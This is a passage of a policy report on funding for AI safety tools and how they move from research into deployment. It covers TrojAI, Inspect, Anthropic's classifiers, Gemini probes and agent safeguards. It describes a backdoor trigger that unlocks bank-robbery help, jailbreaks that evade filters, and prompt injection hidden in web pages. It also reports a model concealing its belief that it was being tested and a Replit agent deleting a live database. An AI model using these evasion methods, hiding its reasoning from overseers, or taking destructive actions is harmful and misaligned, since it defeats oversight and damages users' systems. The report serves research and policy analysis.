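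Britain also has programmes at several stages. The Alignment Project, which the institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million from public and private partners, pays for research on keeping AI systems under control. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million over several years for Safeguarded AI, which aims to produce mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave and to demonstrate them in practical uses. In September 2025 the government announced an £11 million fund for AI assurance, meaning independent checks on whether a system works as its maker claims. The assurance fund, the smallest of the three, is closest to the middle stages. ARIA is also one of the Alignment Project's partners, so adding up the totals could count some money twice.

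The European Union pays more directly for trials. Its Testing and Experimentation Facilities, which opened in 2023, let companies try AI products in realistic settings in manufacturing, health care, farming and cities. The European Commission and member states share the budget of more than €220 million over five years. This is stage 3 work, and the facilities resemble the shared laboratories that PCAST wanted for nanotechnology. But the budget covers all kinds of AI products, and a trial of a crop-picking robot may not help develop a filter or monitor. Only part of the €220 million is safety money, and calculating how much would require the records of individual trials.

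Singapore put S$50 million into a Digital Trust Centre in 2022 and made it the country's AI safety institute in 2024. The centre works on both research and testing. Singapore has also paired companies that use AI with specialist testers, one of the few government efforts aimed directly at trials in real products. Governments can support stage 3 through such pairings, which may cost much less than building a laboratory.

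### Private money

Philanthropy substantially increases the money available for AI safety research. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. That was four times CAISI's annual appropriation and twice what NSF's dedicated programmes had been spending each year. Philanthropic grants mostly fund stages 1 and 2, where public money already goes.

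The leading AI companies do not publish comparable safety budgets. Much of their safety spending is hard to separate from ordinary product development, since the same engineers may make a model both more useful and less dangerous. But companies probably pay for most of stages 4 and 5, because they have to run and maintain the safeguards in their own products. Counting only public money could therefore make the later stages look underfunded when they are not. It could also miss a real shortage if companies maintain tools for themselves and leave downstream developers without any.

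### The count by stage

The table combines the figures above. The amounts cover different years and definitions, so they do not add up to a total.

| Stage | US public money | Public money elsewhere | Main unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Published result | NSF: roughly $80–120 million a year in 2018–22, on the broad definition | UK Alignment Project: £15 million at launch, partly private | NSF grants since 2022; DARPA and IARPA |
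| 2. Reusable code | Part of the NSF money and of NIST's $45 million for AI outside CAISI | Part of ARIA's £59 million | How much of each programme pays for usable software |
| 3. Trial on a current model | Some defence testing; part of CAISI's work on new evaluations | EU facilities: €220 million for all kinds of AI; part of the UK's £11 million assurance fund | The safety share of the EU money; defence contracts; small-business grants |
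| 4. Service in one product | Government testing only: part of CAISI's $10 million | Government testing at the UK institute | What companies spend on their own products |
| 5. Service maintained across products and model versions | Unknown | Unknown | Who pays for upkeep, apart from the companies themselves |

There is too little data to say whether spending dips in the middle stages. The lack of US figures for stages 2 and 3 could mean that agencies spend little there, or that they record the spending under headings such as "research" and "standards". GAO's diagram for nanotechnology had the same weakness, since GAO drew a dip without measuring one. Europe clearly funds the middle stages, although most of that money is not specifically for safety.

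The evidence that total funding is too low is stronger, at least for CAISI. Its appropriation stayed at $10 million for three years while its duties grew, and the sponsor of its bill, the White House science director and outside analysts all say it needs more. But a larger CAISI would mainly give the government better information about AI models. Under the 2027 request, less than $4 million of the increase would go to research contracts and grants, so Congress could double the number of published evaluations with almost no change in the supply of deployable tools.

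## What became of publicly funded safety tools

Six publicly funded projects differed widely in how much people came to rely on their tools. Several organisations outside the British government now depend on Inspect, the government's software for testing AI models. In the United States, the Pentagon paid to adapt tools from two defence research programmes, while two other projects have no confirmed routine user outside the agencies behind them. France's Confiance.ai let manufacturers try safety tools on their own problems, but nearly all the evidence of later use comes from the programme and its partners.

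### Explanation software from DARPA

The Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) produces saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of a picture that most affected an image-recognition model's answer. According to Kitware's *Getting Started with xaitk-saliency*, the toolkit favours black-box methods, which need no access to the model's internals, because testers often lack that access. A typical black-box method hides one patch of the image at a time and records how much the answer changes. The resulting map should show whether a model that identifies tanks actually depends on the sky behind them.

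Kitware, an American software company, built XAITK to collect the results of DARPA's four-year Explainable AI programme in one public repository. Kitware was soon talking to the Pentagon's Joint AI Center about using XAITK in the centre's testing. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which absorbed the centre, later added XAITK to its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). This programme pays contractors to develop compatible test software for the whole Defense Department.

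In November 2024 Kitware (2024) announced a one-year, $2.2 million JATIC contract to keep developing XAITK and a second toolkit, which tests how natural disturbances affect image models. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024) described wider use across the department as a goal and named no military unit that ran the software routinely. XAITK had therefore probably reached stage 2, reusable code, and had public money to take it towards a trial. It got that far because a second agency paid for further work after DARPA's research programme.

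### Robustness tests from GARD

A carefully designed sticker on a tank can make an image-recognition system mistake the tank for a school bus. DARPA's GARD programme developed defences against this kind of deception and software for testing those defences. Its main test platform, Armory, runs a defence against known attacks in a realistic scenario, so researchers can repeat the test and compare results. Armory draws its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library that also covers tampering with training data, copying a model by querying it, and extracting private data from a model.

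DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* (GARD) lists builders including the contractor Two Six Technologies, IBM, Google Research, MITRE and the University of Chicago. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* (ART), IBM started ART and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software, while an IBM team continued to lead development. DARPA (2021) described GARD's role as maturing an existing library into a standard. A private firm therefore paid for the invention, and public money helped with the middle stages.

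As GARD wound down in 2024, DARPA passed some of its tools to CDAO. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA official Matt Turek said the Defense Department could customise them for its own needs. The handover does not show whether anybody used the tools.

Armory needed a great deal of rework. Two Six Technologies explained in *Armory open-source strategy* that it began the JATIC version in 2023 as a direct copy of the GARD version and expected the two to "diverge radically", which they did. It planned to make the JATIC version the next public release and to limit the GARD version to bug fixes and minor updates. *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* describes IBM's work with JATIC on a hardened extension of ART for military uses such as drones and surveillance. Outsiders can confirm that both tools reached stage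 2. Any trials inside the Pentagon could justify a higher rating, but the public accounts don't give their results.

JATIC is the sort of programme that GAO's participants wanted for nanotechnology, with the military as a ready customer. Its weakness is that several tools depend on one office, CDAO. The Department of War still listed JATIC among CDAO's programmes in July 2026, but in November it renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). A reorganised office may have different priorities.

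### TrojAI's backdoor detectors

A backdoor, or Trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model and activates with a trigger. One test model in IARPA's TrojAI programme refused to help rob a bank but agreed when the same request ended with "CalatheaOrnata". A buyer who tested the model without the trigger would not find the backdoor.

TrojAI started in 2020 and funded two main kinds of detector, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up a model. It is fast because it doesn't require running the model, but it works less well on larger models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that reliably produces bad behaviour. It was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions, but it needs much more computing power.

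Arm, Peraton, SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute led the final research teams. NIST and three other laboratories tested the teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen, which is a much stronger check than a score on public data. The detectors, however, often fitted the conditions of one competition round too closely. In one round on language models, four teams separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly, but when the testers tried 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst result fell to about the level of guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, performance dropped only slightly, so the problem did not affect every kind of model equally.

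IARPA wanted software that others could easily integrate and that would detect Trojans quickly and accurately before a model was deployed, but the detectors remained at stages 1 and 2. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models have made traditional detection methods obsolete, partly because there are too many possible inputs to search. The programme evaluated no models with more than about seven billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are far larger. Removing a Trojan without damaging the rest of the model also remains an unsolved problem.

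TrojAI's data has had more use than its detectors. Reese, who managed the programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* that researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which was not part of TrojAI, had used the data to develop a kind of firewall for AI models. He hoped the work would lead to a commercial antivirus system for AI. The final report discusses commercial and government impact but does not name any company or agency using a detector. Other DARPA and IARPA programmes are continuing the research. A grant to harden the existing software would not have solved its main problem, which was that the methods did not work well enough on large models.

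### NIST's Dioptra

Dioptra helps testers measure how an attack changes a model's behaviour and repeat the measurement later. Testers describe an experiment in a short text file, combine ready-made or custom components, and run it through a web page. Dioptra records where every element came from. NIST's *Motivation* explains that users need such tests because they can't see how a model works and would otherwise have to trust it.

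NIST began developing Dioptra as open-source software in 2022 and kept it in an early test version until 26 July 2024, a spokesperson told SC Media. The release that day met part of a presidential order on AI testing. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST kept working on the platform. At a July webinar, NIST (2026) presented a timeline that included further development of Dioptra and tests with genomic models, which analyse genetic data.

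NIST is therefore both Dioptra's maintainer and its clearest known user. That supports a rating of stage 2, or possibly stage 3 for the genomics work. A regular outside user would raise the rating. Timing may partly explain the limited known use outside NIST. NIST began Dioptra before chatbots became the centre of safety testing, and the tool's 2024 release focused on attacks that researchers had mostly studied on older kinds of model.

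### Inspect

Testing an AI agent requires software to set tasks, run the model's code without endangering real computers, score the results and keep a record that others can check. Many evaluation teams used to build all of this themselves.

An evaluator using Inspect supplies a set of tasks and chooses a "solver", the procedure for giving each task to the model. The model can use tools such as a web browser, usually inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains any damage. A "scorer" then marks the result, sometimes using a second model, and Inspect saves a log. Other developers can add their own components, according to UK AISI's *Inspect*.

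The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built Inspect for its own tests of leading models and released it in May 2024. The best evidence of adoption is that two other organisations gave up their own software for it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had run tens of thousands of test samples on its own framework. After a three-month trial of Inspect, it announced in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it would build all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, now advises people starting new projects in *Vivaria* to consider Inspect instead of its earlier tool of the same name. *Hawk* describes a platform METR has built for running large numbers of Inspect evaluations on rented computers.

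Apollo also listed the drawbacks of switching to Inspect. Moving old tests could take weeks and introduce new bugs, and Apollo would have less control over the design and might wait longer for features. It switched partly because Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within minutes or hours and added many features the morning after Apollo asked. Apollo also expected them to maintain the software for at least a few years.

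UK AISI could provide that kind of service because its engineers were on a public payroll. A project grant would not have given it staff who could spend a morning on another organisation's request. The institute also had a practical reason to keep these engineers, since many of its own evaluations run on Inspect and a serious bug would disrupt that work. Dioptra shows that a public payroll is not enough by itself. NIST paid staff to build and maintain Dioptra as open-source test software and released it only about two months after Inspect, but it has no comparable list of users. Apollo's account suggests that quick support and a close match to evaluators' needs made much of the difference.

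Maintenance of Inspect is spreading beyond government. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* lists JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, as a founder at Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit. Meridian now supplies several companion tools for Inspect, and Anthropic has given Meridian its own testing tool, Petri, so that outsiders will regard the results as neutral. The main Inspect code is still in a British government repository. If Meridian takes on more of the work, Inspect will depend on Meridian's income as well as UK AISI's budget.

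### The tests that run on Inspect

Inspect is a framework and doesn't itself include good tests. Many users take their tests from Inspect Evals, a separate collection that UK AISI started with the nonprofit Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. The collection had more than 90 evaluations in September 2025 and over 200 by mid-2026. Its users include UK AISI, METR and CAISI. CAISI based its version of a hacking test on the collection's public code.

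The collection ran short of money while its use was growing. UK AISI had paid Arcadia Impact to manage it since January 2025. That autumn the managers asked for $50,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. They had wanted UK AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5, but budget limits and a new requirement to include VAT meant they would have 1.2. They estimated that this would provide about two thirds of the engineering time needed to answer most bug reports and code submissions promptly.

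Although the managers had an obvious interest in describing a shortage, their account of the collection's faults is detailed and unflattering to them. They had gathered complaints from six people at UK AISI and two at CAISI. Some tests crashed, and others failed without warning, for example by failing to detect that a model had cheated to get its score. A change in outside software could stop a test from working or alter its results unnoticed. Users therefore ran their own checks, which duplicated effort across organisations.

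Donors supplied the $50,000. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, gave $10,000 and argued that a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or even millions. CAISI was one of the tool's users, and $50,000 is half of one per cent of its annual appropriation. A useful tool clearly lacked a modest sum for upkeep, although the shortage came after people had adopted it.

Inspect Evals has since moved again, and *inspect-evals 0.30.0* names Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, as the maintainer. The project now accepts code only from approved contributors and asks everyone else to report faults with logs that demonstrate them, possibly because reviewing volunteers' code takes up much of the maintainers' time. Individual developers face a similar problem. One independent programmer, on whose work Meridian based parts of its own software, asked on Manifund for another $10,000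 to cover a month's work while seeking long-term funding.

The Inspect framework and the tests run on it need separate ratings. Inspect meets the standard for stage 5 because several organisations run it routinely and have kept using it as new models came out. Many of the tests would rate lower because users still have to check whether they work. A regulator who relies on an Inspect result should therefore ask which test produced it and when someone last checked that test.

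UK AISI's approach clearly worked for specialist evaluators, mostly government institutes and nonprofits that already wanted better test software and had the skill to use it. Persuading a hospital software company or a bank to adopt a safety tool is harder, and the named users provide little evidence about firms of that kind.

### Confiance.ai

Confiance.ai tried to reach ordinary industry directly. A factory or aircraft manufacturer needs evidence that an AI component will work reliably before its engineers can build it into a larger system. The programme aimed to provide a method and software tools for every step, from defining what the component should do to monitoring it in operation.

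IRT SystemX, a French technology research institute, led the work from 2021. The French government and large companies paid for it, and nearly fifty partners took part, including laboratories, start-ups and manufacturers. In four years they produced more than 130 guidelines and 50 engineering tools. IRT SystemX sorts the tools into nine groups, such as data management, robustness, explanation and measuring a model's uncertainty.

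Manufacturers supplied the test problems, so the partners could test the tools against real requirements early. They tried them on about a dozen industrial uses, including object detection for self-driving cars, autonomous landing, predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and inspecting manufactured parts without damaging them. Antoine Leblanc, an AI specialist at Renault, told ActuIA, a French AI news site, that the programme gave his company "turnkey tools" tested on cases its own teams had proposed. This gave Confiance.ai an advantage over XAITK and TrojAI, which started from research questions and had to look for users afterwards.

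The trials put some of the tools at or close to stage 3. A more exact rating would need separate results for each tool, because one tool's success in a factory doesn't show that the other 49 work. The tools in these trials may also need less frequent retesting than a chatbot filter, because a model that inspects welds, for example, may do the same job for years.

Evidence of routine use is weaker. IRT SystemX refers to the programme's "widespread adoption" and says the partners hope to make their methods a worldwide standard. The partners helped pay for the tools and proposed the test cases, so their praise during the programme does not show that an outside company would choose the same tools. Even for a partner, "adoption" could mean following some of the guidelines without running any of the software. Better evidence would be a named product that relies on a particular tool, as stage 4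 requires.

The partners prepared for the end of the programme by setting up the European Trustworthy AI Association in 2025. b2match's *European Trustworthy AI Association* describes it as a nonprofit that keeps the guidelines and tools up to date. Businesses have also built services around the work. According to ActuIA, Airbus Protect offers tools for complying with regulations, the consultancy Sopra Steria helps companies put trustworthy AI into production, and the partners planned a start-up to sell software for managing AI components. If customers pay for these services, part of Confiance.ai will stay in use through other firms' products, even if few people download the original tools.

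Confiance.ai offers encouraging but incomplete evidence for shared industrial programmes. It got manufacturers to try safety tools on their own problems, which most research grants do not attempt. Finding out whether this method leads to lasting use would require asking the partners in 2027 or 2028 which of the 50 tools they still run.

### What adoption figures measure

A download count does not measure how many people used a package, because automated systems may reinstall it every time a developer changes some code, while a large company may download it once and share an internal copy. Counts can also miss users when a package changes its name. The original Armory was called "armory-testbed", while the Pentagon's version appeared first as "charmory" and then as "armory-library", so a count for the original name alone would leave out the users who switched.

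Stars on GitHub, a website for sharing code, work like bookmarks, and a project's count mostly grows over time. ART had 6,028 stars in June 2026, according to the research index OpenTrain, but its developers had last changed the code about six months earlier. The pause does not prove neglect, because a stable library may not need constant changes, but it does show that popularity and maintenance need to be checked separately.

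TrojAI's teams published more than 150 papers, and Reese called the scientific impact "massive", but no detector from the programme has a confirmed operational user.

In 2024 UK AISI counted over 50 contributors to Inspect, including other safety institutes and AI companies. Two years later Inspect had more than 240. This growth suggests that people use the tool and care enough to improve it. But some contributors may have made only one small correction, and someone has to review every contribution.

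A named user's own statement is the best of these measures, particularly if the user gave up an alternative. Second-hand accounts can be misleading. UK AISI's announcement suggests that Apollo switched because Inspect already had features that would take months to build, but Apollo had written that it expected Inspect to add them. Both accounts support the claim that Apollo adopted Inspect, but only Apollo's shows that it was also relying on future maintenance.

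The Pentagon tools may have more users than the public record shows, because military units and companies often have good reasons not to reveal their safeguards. A funder can partly solve this problem by requiring a confidential report from each user two years after a grant ends.

### How the six cases compare

The table lists separately the parts of a project that had different histories. The stages are those that outsiders can confirm.

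| Tool | Stage | Known use | Who maintains it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 5 | UK AISI, Apollo, METR | UK AISI, with companion tools from Meridian and others | Adopted |
| Inspect Evals | Varies by test | UK AISI, CAISI, METR | Generality Labs | Adopted, after donors covered a shortage |
| ART | 2 | Researchers; basis for a Pentagon version | IBM's team, under the Linux Foundation | Partly absorbed into other tools |
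| Armory | 2 | Researchers; the Pentagon's test programme | Two Six Technologies | Absorbed into a Pentagon version |
| XAITK | 2 | The Pentagon's test programme | Kitware | Kept alive by public money |
| Dioptra | 2 | NIST | NIST | Kept alive by public money |
| TrojAI detectors | 1 to 2 | Research only | No known product maintainer | Abandoned as products; the data lives on |
| Confiance.ai | About 3 for some tools | Trials by partners | European Trustworthy AI Association | Partly absorbed into services; routine use unconfirmed |

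These cases show that publicly funded safety tools can reach routine use, and that governments sometimes pay for the middle stages, as with JATIC, Confiance.ai and UK AISI's engineers. They can't show how often tools succeed. Even if the six projects were a random sample, one clear success would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to 64 per cent.

The sample is also far from random. All six projects had a name, a website and enough money to attract attention, while a typical university grant may leave only a paper and code that no longer runs. The sample therefore probably overstates the success of publicly funded tools. But a tool that a company has quietly built into its own product may be hard to trace to the original grant, which would understate that success. None of the cases is from Asia, where Singapore's AI Verify testing toolkit would be an obvious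 candidate.

A fair sample would start with grants rather than tools. Researchers could list every award for AI safety software that public agencies made between 2018 and 2021, draw 100 at random, and find out what each had produced five years later. The 500 National Science Foundation grants that the Federation of American Scientists sampled would be a useful start, but the list would also need defence contracts and awards from other countries. Two people who did not know the size of each grant could rate the results on the five-stage scale, then ask the grant holders why work stopped. If 15 of the 100 projects had reached routine use, the true rate would probably lie between about 8 and 22 per cent, which is precise enough to compare kinds of funding programme.

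## Safety techniques that reached products, and who paid

AI companies have taken several safety techniques from research papers into products with millions of users, mostly at their own expense and sometimes within months. This is the strongest evidence against a general gap between research and use. But in each case the company owned the model, could test the technique on its own traffic, and had its own reason to want it. Firms that build on another company's model usually lack at least one of these advantages.

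### Training on human feedback

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI system towards a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. A person watched pairs of short video clips of the system's behaviour and picked the better one. The researchers used these choices to train a second model that predicted which behaviour people would prefer, then trained the first system to behave in ways the second model rated highly. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

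The method took about five years to reach a mass product. OpenAI applied it to text in 2019 and to summaries in 2020. In January 2022 the company made InstructGPT, a set of models trained this way, the default for developers who rented its models, and released ChatGPT that November. In the revised procedure, about 40 contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers also mixed in some of the original training text, because training on feedback alone made the model worse at some standard tasks.

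Private money paid for nearly all of this. In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit funded by donations, including a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy, and Google owned DeepMind. By the time of InstructGPT, OpenAI had commercial investors, chiefly Microsoft. These investors had good reason to pay, since people preferred the answers of a small feedback-trained model to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A technique that improves the product this much doesn't need a safety budget, so its adoption is a poor guide to what happens to tools that only prevent harm.

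### Anthropic's classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are a better test, because a filter that blocks requests adds cost and annoys some customers. Anthropic's engineers start with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution. Language models turn the list into thousands of example conversations and rewrite them in different styles and languages. The engineers then train the filters on these conversations. In the original design, one filter checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the model generates it and can stop the output partway. To cover a new danger, the engineers edit the list and generate new examples.

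Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described a prototype that was hard to beat but unusable. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and paid out $95,000 in rewards. Nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten test questions about weapons. But the prototype would have refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Cunningham and colleagues compared four later designs a year afterwards:

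| Version | Refusals of real traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About 44 per cent | Filters built from the same large model they guarded |
| Improved version, January 2025 | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters | 23.7 per cent on top of running the model |
| Two separate filters, rebuilt for comparison | 0.073 per cent | 100 (baseline for the rows below) |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 0.038 per cent | 150 |
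| Cheap filter first, better filter for suspicious cases | 0.036 per cent | 28 |
| Probe first, then probe and filter together | 0.050 per cent | 3.5 |

Part of the fall from 44 to 0.38 per cent came from a narrower scope, because the prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the improved version covered only chemical ones. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the broader list, it refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic. That is still a 25-fold reduction, and it came from ordinary engineering: a longer list of permitted content, new alarm thresholds and more varied training examples. Switching to a smaller underlying model reduced the computation needed.

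In new attacks, some users scattered a forbidden question across computer code and asked the model to reassemble it. Others told the model to use innocent names for dangerous chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless to a filter that checked only the answer. Anthropic responded by replacing its pair of filters with one that reads both sides of the conversation, but this cost 50 per cent more to run. The company then cut the cost by adding a cheaper check that screens traffic first. In the final design, this check is a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, and it passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the more expensive filter.

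Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold saving in compute relative to the single filter, which uses the most compute of the four designs. Compared with the older pair of filters, the saving is about 29-fold. The new design accounts for less of the improvement in refusals. The rebuilt version of the old pair already refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic, so most of the fall from 0.38 per cent must have other causes, such as different thresholds.

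It is less certain that the final design is also harder to beat. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. At the older rate, they would have found between three and four on average in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The two groups of attackers also faced different questions and rewards.

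Anthropic moved quickly from paper to product, publishing the first results in January 2025 and putting filters of this kind in front of Claude Opus 4 that May. It tested the final design in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025. The company paid for the development, partly because its own safety policy committed it to such protections before releasing more capable models. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, attacked versions of the system to find its weaknesses, so public money reached the middle stages as expert testing of a private company's tool.

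### Probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind took a similar path with probes. As a language model processes text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of thousands of numbers. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the text is harmful. Because the model has already computed the numbers, the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it.

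Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a public university, introduced such probes in 2016 to study how neural networks work. Nearly ten years later, Kramár and colleagues adapted them to spot requests to Gemini, Google's main AI model, for help with cyberattacks. Google paid for the work that made the probes fit for a product.

Much of that work concerned long prompts. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole text, so one harmful request among hundreds of thousands of words of code barely changes the result. In tests, this kind of probe missed 99 per cent of attacks hidden in long prompts. A probe that uses only the highest scores can raise a false alarm over a few stray ones, and one of this type flagged 82 per cent of harmless long prompts. The researchers chose a version that averages the scores over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average.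 It missed 3 per cent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of the harmless prompts. Their design also let them train on short texts alone, whereas training on long ones would have cost about 22 times as much.

The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. Its error, weighted to penalise false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily, was 2.6 per cent, compared with 2.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Combining the two gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. The probe did worst on attacks disguised as part of a story, missing 42 per cent of them, while Flash missed 21 per cent. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

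By November 2026 a smaller company, Reflection AI, had also built a probe for its model, Beam. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), who work there, describe it in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They give three reasons why few companies use probes: probes are less accurate than a language model, they often cannot show which part of a conversation is harmful, and someone has to build them into the software that runs the model.

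Their own probe caught 93 per cent of harmful passages in long agent sessions, against 73 per cent for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model used as a monitor. The probe flagged about 5 per cent of harmless sessions in that test, which included many difficult cases, and 0.56 per cent of ordinary coding sessions. Kimi K3 flagged only 0.03 per cent of the coding sessions, though it classified each one as a whole. Running on one extra processor, the probe reduced the model's output by 0.6 per cent when 64 people used the model at once. The team also replayed attacks that had worked on Beam, and the share that succeeded unnoticed fell from 8.3 to 0.6 per cent. Those attackers had never faced the probe, so people who can experiment against it will probably do better.

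### Watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published an influential method in January 2023, with funding that included US defence and National Science Foundation grants. Before the model chooses each word, the method uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a favoured one. Anyone with the key can later count the favoured words in a text. If half the vocabulary is favoured, 200 words by a human author should contain about 100 favoured words. A count of 140 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten million such texts.

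Google DeepMind developed its own version of the text watermark as part of SynthID, which already marked images, and added it to Gemini's text in May 2024. It chooses each word by having possible next words compete in a series of rounds, using the secret key to determine the winners. The designers could set it up to keep the model's word choices the same on average, which answered the worry that a watermark would make the writing worse. Google compared about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses and found no meaningful difference in users' ratings. It published the method and released the code that October. Google paid for the product, but publicly funded researchers had helped establish the field.

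A working tool can go unreleased for reasons unrelated to research funding. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had had a watermark for ChatGPT's text ready for about a year. Nearly a third of the ChatGPT users OpenAI surveyed said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. The company also pointed out that people can remove the mark by having another model reword the text, and that the mark might stigmatise non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT. A watermark mainly benefits teachers, editors and other readers, while the company that adds it risks losing customers, and a grant to improve the software would not have changed that.

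### Turning internal activity into text

Anthropic has also built tools that describe a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences, which could reveal problems that a probe would miss because nobody trained it to look for them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training two copies of a language model together. The first turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the second tries to recover the numbers from that description alone. A more accurate recovery indicates that the description contains more information about the numbers.

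This training does not require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked important findings by other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so.

Anthropic published the method in May 2026. In December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools for translating internal activity into text were becoming the basis of monitors that the company runs in production, but that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The seven months from paper to product leave out the time before publication when Anthropic was already using the tool in its audits. When the same company does the research and sells the product, the publication date is a poor starting point for measuring delay.

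The update also says that Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to concentrate on fully explaining how neural networks work, now puts more effort into research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only what they write will miss more. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. If companies keep moving in this direction, the shortage in interpretability may be in long-term basic research, the stage that public funders already know how to support.

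### Agent safeguards that stayed in the laboratory

AI agents can run commands, edit files and send messages, so a malicious instruction hidden in a web page can do real damage. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, compared the research on this problem with 21 agent systems in commercial or public use, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, as of April 2026. They sorted the safeguards in which a person plays some part into five types:

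| Safeguard | How it works | Papers | Systems, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission settings | The user limits which files, sites or programs the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |
| Human approval | The agent asks before a sensitive action | 5 | 15 |
| Written rules | Someone states what the agent may and may not do | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labels | The system tracks which data came from unreliable sources | 8 | 0 |
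| Intent anchoring | A model checks each action against the user's original request | 5 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues call the last two types the most heavily studied, but their counts don't support this. Written rules had the most papers, and intent anchoring had no more papers than human approval. The more reliable finding is that two types with 13 papers between them had no known deployment. This finding is based on public documents, though, and a company might run such a check without announcing it. The study also left out defences that don't involve people, so it provides little evidence about filters and probes.

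A shortage of public money probably does not explain the zeros. Researchers at Microsoft and Google, which both sell agents, designed some of the best-known trust-labelling systems. One, CaMeL, restricts what an agent can do with each piece of data, so that text from an unknown website cannot trigger a payment. It completed 77 per cent of the tasks in its tests with guaranteed security, which is impressive for research, but customers would expect an agent to do many of the remaining tasks too.

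The safeguards in use have serious faults. One coding task can produce dozens of requests for approval, and people soon click "yes" without reading them. Permissions also tend to grow, because users often choose "always allow" and few products make that choice easy to reverse. In July 2025 a Replit agent deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to settings that gave the agent too much access.

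RTBAS, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, asks for approval only when an action looks risky. In controlled experiments it stopped every targeted attack and made the agent only 2 per cent less useful, yet none of the 21 products had adopted this approach. Of the undeployed methods in the study, it is the best candidate for a real gap between research and use, because it addresses a known weakness in products and has promising results. A trial with real users would show whether the 2 per cent figure holds outside the laboratory.

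### What researchers study and what developers do

Two broader studies suggest that the gap is wider for ordinary uses of AI. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five large companies and six American universities, and identified 1,178 as safety or reliability research. Company papers increasingly focused on training and testing models before release. Only 4 per cent of the company papers and 6 per cent of the university papers addressed high-stakes deployment issues, such as medical or financial use, persuasion, misinformation and hallucinations.

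The similarity of the two figures matters more than the difference, because it shows that neither companies nor universities did much research on these subjects. Public research money was therefore not filling the gap left by companies. Strauss and colleagues partly blame a lack of data, since only the companies can see how people use their products and what goes wrong.

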